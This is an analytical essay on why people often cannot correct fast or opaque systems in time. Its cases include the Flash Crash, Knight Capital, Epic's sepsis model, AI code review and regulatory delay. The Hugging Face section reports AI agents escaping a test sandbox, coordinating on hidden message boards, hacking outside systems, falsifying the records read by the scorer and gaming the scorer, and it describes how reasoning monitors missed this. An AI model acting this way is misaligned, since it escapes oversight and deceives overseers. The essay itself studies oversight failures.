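CME's software triggers such a pause when it calculates that customers' automatic sell orders are about to push the price past a set limit. The SEC (2010) had already dated the rebound to the five-second pause in slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC that May. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is falling but long enough for new orders to arrive, and the joint report found that buying interest grew during the halt. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one crash is not enough evidence to tell whether the buyers would have returned without it.

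*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they traded much as they had on the previous three days. It attributes the crash to a brief period when investors wanted to sell much more than other investors wanted to buy. Short-term traders would buy the excess and hold it until more buyers arrived, but only at a much lower price. If that is right, speed mattered mainly because the selling arrived before the slower buyers did.

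The pause covered only the E-mini. Individual shares trade on many exchanges, and some kept falling after 2:45. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too sharply, which protected each firm but left even fewer buyers. Some shares sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. Part of the damage could therefore still be reversed hours later, which is unusual for a fast system. The regulators published their full explanation on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

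In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. These events were much more frequent at durations below about a second. Johnson and colleagues argued that people drop out of the market at that speed, leaving many programs to compete with one another.

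Golub, Keane and Poon had offered a simpler explanation for similar events in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), attributing them largely to a type of order that sweeps through the offers on one exchange without waiting for prices elsewhere. A single large order of this kind can move a price ten times in a row. If this explanation is right, many of the events in the count result from a quirk of US trading rules, and programs need not have reacted to one another. Under either explanation, nobody could have stepped in before such an event was over.

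### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in its own software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traces the mistake to 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

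When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began filling the same orders over and over. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff quickly saw the unwanted positions building up at the opening, but understanding the cause took far longer. The technology team searched for it while the system went on trading, and in one attempt at a fix they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight could have disconnected the system without knowing the cause, but it had no clear guidance on when to do so.

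Knight also had warning before the 45 minutes began. According to the SEC (2013), the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The first went out at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the opening, when fixing the fault would have cost almost nothing. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

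The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If these positions grew at a steady rate, a working limit would have stopped the system within the first second.

### Intrusions into computer networks

Intruders in a computer network can also move faster than its defenders can confer. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite 2026 reports by two security companies. CrowdStrike documented an AI-assisted intrusion spreading from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. Mandiant recorded a 22-second gap before intruders passed their access to others.

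Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi conclude that people who have to notice an alert, assess it, escalate it and act cannot intervene in so short a time. They propose software that would permit, modify or block AI systems' actions in under a tenth of a second, but they have not tested it.

Their conclusion is right about that one step. But an intruder who has reached a second machine usually still has to find something worth stealing or damaging, and defenders may catch the intrusion then. The paper does not say whether these times are typical or extreme, and companies that sell fast defences have a commercial interest in alarming figures.

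### Deciding in advance

If people cannot react in time, they can still decide beforehand what should happen. A circuit breaker is a rule that software follows to halt a system when it crosses a threshold. People can choose the threshold without time pressure, and once the system stops, they have time to find the cause. Proposals to authorise government powers before an emergency use the same idea.

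A circuit breaker needs a threshold for something software can measure, and that measurement has to track the harm. Knight limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but on 1 August the problem was the number of orders. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it, a check that would have exposed the error almost at once. Choosing a measurement is harder for AI agents, whose harmful actions may look ordinary one at a time. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe a March 2026 incident at Meta that began when an agent posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum.

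The system also has to be safe once it has stopped. A futures market can close for five seconds with little harm. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely switch off, so its makers want a driver ready to take over. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

A halt in one market is less useful if selling can continue in another. During the Flash Crash, CME could halt its own market but had no authority over the exchanges where shares were trading. In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and brief automatic pauses like its own across all markets for shares and share derivatives. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* likewise called for a more standardised system of "deep breath mechanisms".

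Circuit breakers can also do harm by tripping too easily. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before a halt could trap them, which would have made the falls worse.

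False alarms become a bigger problem as operating speed rises. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand. Staff then have a thousand harmless actions to review each day. At five minutes each, that is more than 80 hours of work, enough to keep ten people busy full time. Managers will be tempted to loosen the monitor's threshold, and reviewers will be tempted to approve actions without looking.

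### Narrow tools and rival armies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a similar worry in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that if a person has to approve every action an AI system takes, usually either that person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods such as monitoring, circuit breakers and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions.

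They also think that high speed is irrelevant in most areas of human work. For the few tasks that require superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers are good at building narrow automated tools to handle the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

The response to the Flash Crash gives this view some support. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the crash as a failure that led to new curbs on trading. But although it is easier to build checks around a narrow tool than a general one, someone still has to build them. Knight had not done so for its order router, which was also a narrow automated tool.

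Competition can also increase the number of tasks that require superhuman speed. Nobody needed to trade shares in milliseconds until some firms began doing it and others had to keep up.

Armed forces are under the same pressure. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", in which the automated systems of hostile countries react to one another and escalate a conflict before commanders can intervene. No authority can halt rival armies the way a stock exchange can halt all trading, and a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards as a trade can. Each side also keeps its software secret, so neither can test beforehand how the two systems will interact.

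No flash war has happened, and the risk depends on how much authority armed forces give to automated systems. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their confidence in narrow tools does not contradict Scharre's warning. A country could install circuit breakers in its own weapons, but stopping them is unsafe if the enemy's keep firing. Commanders who expect this will be reluctant to set a threshold that might stop their weapons during a real attack.

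## How opacity delays the discovery of errors

An error can do harm for years before anyone who could fix it hears about it, even when nobody is trying to hide it. This delay, called the detection lag, tends to be longer when a system is opaque, meaning that people cannot tell what it is doing, why, or with what effects. Opacity can also slow the search for the cause. Both delays give a growing problem time to keep doubling before anyone acts.

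### Secrecy, lack of expertise and unreadable systems

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity in software that sorts and ranks, such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Other systems are open to inspection, but most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them. Some machine-learning systems are hard for anyone to understand because of how the algorithms work and the scale at which people use them.

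Secrecy mainly delays detection. Customers who see a product fail don't know how its maker tested it, and each may blame the failure on bad luck. The maker knows about the tests but may never hear of the failures.

People without the relevant expertise cannot understand a warning even when it reaches them. If a government agency published every line of the program that calculates benefits, most claimants still could not find a mistake in it.

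Even an expert with full access has trouble finding the cause of an error in an unreadable system. Knight Capital's fault was hard to find quickly, but it was at least in readable code. A neural network has no faulty line of code to find, and developers may not think to test the input on which it fails.

These obstacles also take different amounts of time to remove. A company can end its own secrecy in a day. Training enough people to audit technical systems takes years, and nobody knows how long it will take to make large neural networks readable, or whether anyone can do it fully.

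### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that makes organs fail, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, built a program that scores each patient's risk every 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic developed the program with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals later used it.

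Researchers usually grade such a program by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review of this research, adds that the program caught only 33% of sepsis cases in that study and that only 12% of its alerts were right.

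Epic and the researchers disagreed about when sepsis begins, one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had relied on billing codes and dated the onset by when clinicians intervened. By then a doctor already suspects sepsis, so an alert just before the intervention may tell the doctor nothing new.

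*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. It evaluated the program three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time ignoring scores after a certain point.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient leaves hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Scores before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
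| Scores before the criteria and before any sign that doctors suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test counted as signs that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the program could often use their suspicions. It did slightly worse than guessing when it had no such orders to use.

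No single order explains the whole drop. Leaving out scores from after a blood culture order had the largest effect of the four orders, lowering the AUC to 0.53 by itself. Scores from early in a stay also rest on less data, which could account for part of the decline. Still, University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) draws the natural conclusion that the program was responding to what doctors had already done.

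A statistician could have read this program without much trouble. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the patient's record by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But Epic treated it as proprietary. Even publishing the weights might not have revealed the program's weakness, which was in how Epic defined success. To see it, someone needed to know both how the program was graded and how doctors treat suspected sepsis.

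The patients in the first study were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, and the results came out in June 2021. Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the second version uses a newer definition of sepsis, which did not exist when the company developed the first. The corrected product came out about three years after the last of those hospital stays, and hospitals then had to install it.

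Independent researchers also took years to test the new version thoroughly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four health systems. That is a clear improvement, although results varied between hospitals and most alerts were still false alarms. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for patients' stays as a whole and only 0.62 for individual scores. A hospital that sees only the higher figure could repeat the same mistake.

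### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to distinguish when things happened from when people found out about them.

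| Event (all dates 2026) | Happened | Noticed | Outsiders notified | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave one another messages on an internal server | from 12 May | late May, by one OpenAI team | none | 5 August |
| Agents gain administrator rights on that server | 26 June | alert on 27 June, break-in recognised on 5 July | the server software's maker, 6 July | by 26 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by Hugging Face before 16 July, by OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | by Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
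| Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | 13–19 July | 19 July | none | 5 August |

OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message board in a conference presentation on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to connect it to its own agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its data were affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced because of the attack.

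Most of the early evidence could be read without interpreting the neural networks themselves, because the agents wrote their messages largely in English. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered the break-in on the server, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access.

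About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and 20 July. For part of that time, the information had not reached the right people. On 27 June, staff who could presumably have stopped the test had the information but misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and did not act on others. The technical report adds that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take specialists from several teams. This resembles the opacity that Burrell attributes to a lack of expertise, except that here the expertise probably existed within the same company.

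OpenAI also blames gaps in its monitoring. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and other models scan this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the tests in question. It claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, specifically for the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one on 27 June.

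Outsiders cannot fully check this account. OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR found OpenAI forthcoming and says that the company made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. But the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope, so the explanation of why OpenAI did not heed the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

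### Too much to read

Another obstacle for METR's researchers, unrelated to secrecy, was the amount of material. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack. At one minute each, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read them. The researchers also had some 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Even if every message is readable, the whole can be opaque because nobody has time to read it.

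Software companies face a milder version of this problem every day. Programmers usually submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. AI tools now write code much faster than people can read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had doubled after roughly nine months of use.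 The company came close to its target in April 2026.

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
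| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the percentages and the threefold growth are measured from about the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written human comment rose by around two thirds. People at this company were doing more careful review, but it covered a shrinking share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

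So far this has not led to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but note that these measures miss many defects and anything that makes code harder to maintain over time. Perhaps the company's reviewers used to spend much of their time on changes that didn't need it. Or the changes may contain errors that have not yet surfaced, as would be expected if errors now take longer to detect.

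The study has other limits. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the estimated size of the initial jump depends a lot on the statistical method. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. They also could not separate the effects of successive AI models, because each release coincided with a general rise in use.

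Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap vanishes when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote together with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from people with little stake in the code got quicker approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

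Companies can use AI to review the code that AI writes, and most developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) already used it to understand pull requests. But the survey found no sign that this solves the problem of volume. Automated reviewers also produce text that someone has to read, and 89% of respondents said they check whether the AI's comments are valid.

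### Whether AI systems are becoming easier to read

Current AI agents are in one respect less opaque than a neural network that classifies loan applications. The network gives a score and no reasons, while an agent writes pages of reasoning as it works. From this text, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. Hugging Face's own records could hardly have shown that motive. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway.

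OpenAI also searched the reasoning text from past training runs. It found that severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The evidence had existed in readable text for weeks before anyone looked for it.

Written reasoning is useful only if it is reasonably complete and honest, and nothing about how a neural network operates guarantees that. The agents in the Hugging Face case believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, and they put considerable effort into ways of altering those records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but it shows that developers cannot assume the record is accurate once a model has something to gain from changing it.

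A related problem is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well there and differently in use. The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about how the test would be scored, and some had read the research paper that describes it. They tried to get around a check that they wrongly thought OpenAI's version of the scorer included. In many cases this mistake kept them attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer they needed.

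Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If that result holds up, the test overstated how badly customers' systems would behave, though it measured what the models could do accurately enough.

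Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on what a model writes by studying the activity inside its network. They look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts or steps of reasoning, then change those patterns to see whether the output changes as expected. In principle, this could expose a model whose written reasoning does not match what it is computing. Researchers can partly explain some behaviours of large models, but they cannot yet trace why a frontier model took a given action the way a programmer can trace a fault in ordinary code.

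A single agent is probably easier to follow today than a neural network was when Burrell wrote. But a company may now run tens of thousands of agents, and some have tampered with the records that people would read. I guess that opacity is increasing on balance for the people who have to supervise them, although better automated monitors could reverse that.

### Checking results instead

Perhaps nobody needs to understand how these systems work internally. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and drug regulators care more about clinical trial results than about complete explanations of how drugs work. Researchers exposed the weakness in Epic's program by comparing its scores with what happened to patients, without needing its weights. Epic's second version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the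 first, but it works better by most measures.

This argument is good when the results are easy to observe and the auditor knows which ones to check. Knowing a little about how a system works can help the auditor choose, and can save years of auditing the wrong result. Kamran and colleagues found that the same program looked excellent or useless depending on which scores they counted. Anyone who knew that the program used doctors' orders would have had an obvious reason to exclude scores produced after those orders.

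ExploitGym is a harder case to judge by results alone. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, and METR understands that the scorer would have accepted them. An auditor who looked only at scores would have concluded that the model was very capable. In a similar case, OpenAI found that an agent in training had copied a piece of software it was supposed to recreate and earned a high reward.

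A better audit of the results might have caught the cheating. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. If testers deliberately include some unsolvable tasks, a correct answer to one of them is a warning sign. But testers would have to know which tasks are unsolvable, and some of ExploitGym's were unsolvable by accident.

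Waiting for results also means finding errors late. With a disappointing sepsis alarm, the wait was harmful but tolerable, because a hospital could switch the alarm off and doctors were still looking after the patients it missed. Hugging Face, by contrast, learned of the intrusion only after the agents were inside its systems. Understanding how a technology works can provide an earlier warning, as it did with CFCs.

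## How long institutions take to decide

After a warning reaches someone who understands it, a person or body with authority still has to decide what to do. Governments usually take years to decide. Researchers have measured this delay in two areas with good records, workplace safety and medicines.

### Workplace safety rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most American workplaces. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. According to its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the standards took an average of seven years and nine months to issue. The fastest took 15 months, and a rule on construction scaffolds took 19 years.

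GAO measured the time from when OSHA first announced that it was working on a standard to when it published the final rule. The 93-month average therefore leaves out any years in which workers were already getting hurt but OSHA had not started work, as well as the time employers needed to comply. It also covers only finished standards. OSHA had been working on silica, a dust that scars the lungs, since 1997 and on beryllium since 2000, and had finished neither standard when GAO reported. Slow cases like these don't enter the average until they end, so 93 months is probably too low.

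But OSHA is unusually slow. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that GAO's auditors found OSHA's process takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. If those comparisons use the same average, the EPA needs roughly five years and the Transportation Department at most four.

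### Harmful medicines

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) collects cases from around the world in which companies or regulators took a medicine off the market because of its side effects. Nearly all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
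|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported harm to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

For the middle half of the 462 medicines, the time from report to withdrawal ranged from 1 to 15 years.

Detecting harm sooner apparently did little to speed up decisions to withdraw drugs. Reports of harm appeared sooner after launch for newer drugs, but among drugs launched after 1960, the time from the first report to the first withdrawal did not shrink consistently, and an early report did not lead to a quicker withdrawal. The data may also understate the delays for the newest drugs, because a drug launched in 2005 was included only if it was withdrawn within about eight years.

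The six-year median covers only the time up to the first withdrawal in any country. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country, although some of those may never have been sold elsewhere. The study also leaves out harmful medicines that stayed on the market with a warning label, and it could not measure the time between a patient's reaction and the first published report.

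But not all of the six years was wasted. The first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, and the apparent link between the medicine and the harm may be a coincidence. For 71% of the medicines, such case reports were still the best evidence available when the medicine was withdrawn.

### Three kinds of lag

The two studies time different parts of the correction loop. Liu (2026) offers a way to sort them in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which divides the delay in governing robots that run on general AI models into three parts. Observational lag is the time until people can reliably see where a technology is in use and what it is doing. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

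Suppose robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while people still pick and pack. Nobody loses a job at first, so employment statistics don't change, though the pace of work and the hours may already have changed. The delay in noticing these changes is observational lag. If a ministry then takes two years to act on what it learns, those two years are institutional lag. Money for retraining may take another year to arrive after that.

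In the medicines data, the time from launch to first report is roughly the observational lag, and the time from that report to withdrawal is roughly the institutional lag. GAO timed part of institutional lag. Neither study covers distributive lag, such as how long injured patients waited for compensation.

Liu counts the start of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. This standard is generous, since OSHA began work on scaffolds in 1977 and did not publish the rule until 1996, and the work did not make builders any safer in the meantime. Liu is more convincing in warning that speed alone can mislead. A regulator may respond promptly to every deployment it knows about and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of their deployments.

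### Laws on AI

European Union legislators had to rewrite their AI law while they were working on it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use and placed heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use because the same model can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts.

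National governments had started adding rules for general-purpose AI to the EU's draft AI Act by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament added its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the rules from August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

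The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but in 2026 the EU postponed them. According to Liu, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery.

American states have moved faster, partly because their laws require less. California, New York and Illinois mainly require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California's governor signed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

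New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the final version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state opened a registration portal before that date and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

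Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists only two duties that start in January 2027: a yearly disclosure of who owns and runs the company, and a ban on false statements about risk. Some reports give that month as the law's starting date, but safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly independent audits start in January 2028. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* also gives January 2028 for the frameworks and audits.

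The table below shows how many times METR's time horizon would double in each interval, first with the long-run doubling time of about seven months and then with the more recent one of about four months.

| Law | Interval | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force | 39 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
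| EU AI Act | Proposal to first high-risk duties | 79 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to last high-risk duties | 87 | 12.4 | 21.8 |
| EU AI Act | Entry into force to duties on general-purpose models | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature to first duties | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature to first duties | 6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature to main duties | 18 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
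| California SB 53 | Signature to first duties | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The slower pace fits 2021 and 2022 better, and the faster one fits recent years. METR's measurements also give about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a count that doesn't depend on an assumed pace. Parliament was still drafting its rules for general-purpose models when that period began, and the Commission still could not fine anyone for breaking them when it ended.

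Developers of general-purpose models had about a year to prepare after enactment in both Europe and New York. Europe looks much slower if its count starts at the proposal and New York's starts at the signature. Counting from the signature also leaves out failed attempts. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the state had no comparable law until he signed SB 53 a year later.

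In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. Few of them came from industry, and they answered before the EU AI Act was in force. But if they are right, the 63 months until the Commission gained its enforcement powers are a better measure of Europe's speed than the 39 months until the Act became law.

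Counting in doublings also exaggerates how quickly some rules become outdated. A duty to report accidents works much the same after ten doublings as before. The New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold will probably become outdated sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing.

These laws set short reporting deadlines of 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and 72 hours in New York. But the 72 hours start only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, the delay came before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, so a deadline of this kind would have saved little time.

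### Why decisions take so long

Much of OSHA's delay comes from the evidence it has to collect. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not determined that exposure under the existing limit posed a "significant risk". OSHA took seven years to issue a replacement. It now generally calculates the risk separately for each health standard. It must also show that employers in each industry can meet the standard and afford to do so. If someone sues, judges check whether "substantial evidence" supports the rule, a stricter test than most agencies face.

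Consultation adds more time. Some rules require a panel of small businesses, which takes about eight months. Getting permission to survey an industry takes at least a year. After OSHA proposes a rule, it holds public hearings where opponents can sometimes cross-examine witnesses, and it has to consider the opponents' submissions.

OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers are in grave danger. It must then put a permanent standard in place within six months, but permanent standards normally take years. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned five of them at least in part. In the last case, OSHA estimated that six months of a lower asbestos limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found the projection too uncertain, and OSHA had issued no more emergency standards by 2012.

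The asbestos case is a bad precedent for anyone who wants to restrict AI based on a forecast. Doctors had decades of data showing that asbestos was harmful, but the judges objected to the estimate of how much harm six more months of exposure would cause. Nobody has comparable data on the risks of a newly released AI model.

Regulators are also short of people who know the technology. OSHA typically assigns about five staff to a new standard, and they generally visit a workplace only if the employer agrees. Nagar and Eaves (2026) warn in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that the technical information many governments receive about AI may be months or even years out of date.

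A decision can also fail at any veto point, a stage where someone can block it. OSHA finished a rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries in 2000, but Congress overturned it. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Act could therefore end up in court.

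Delay in one legislature can speed up decisions in others. The state senator who sponsored SB 315, Illinois's AI regulation bill, said legislators there were not willing to wait for Congress, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

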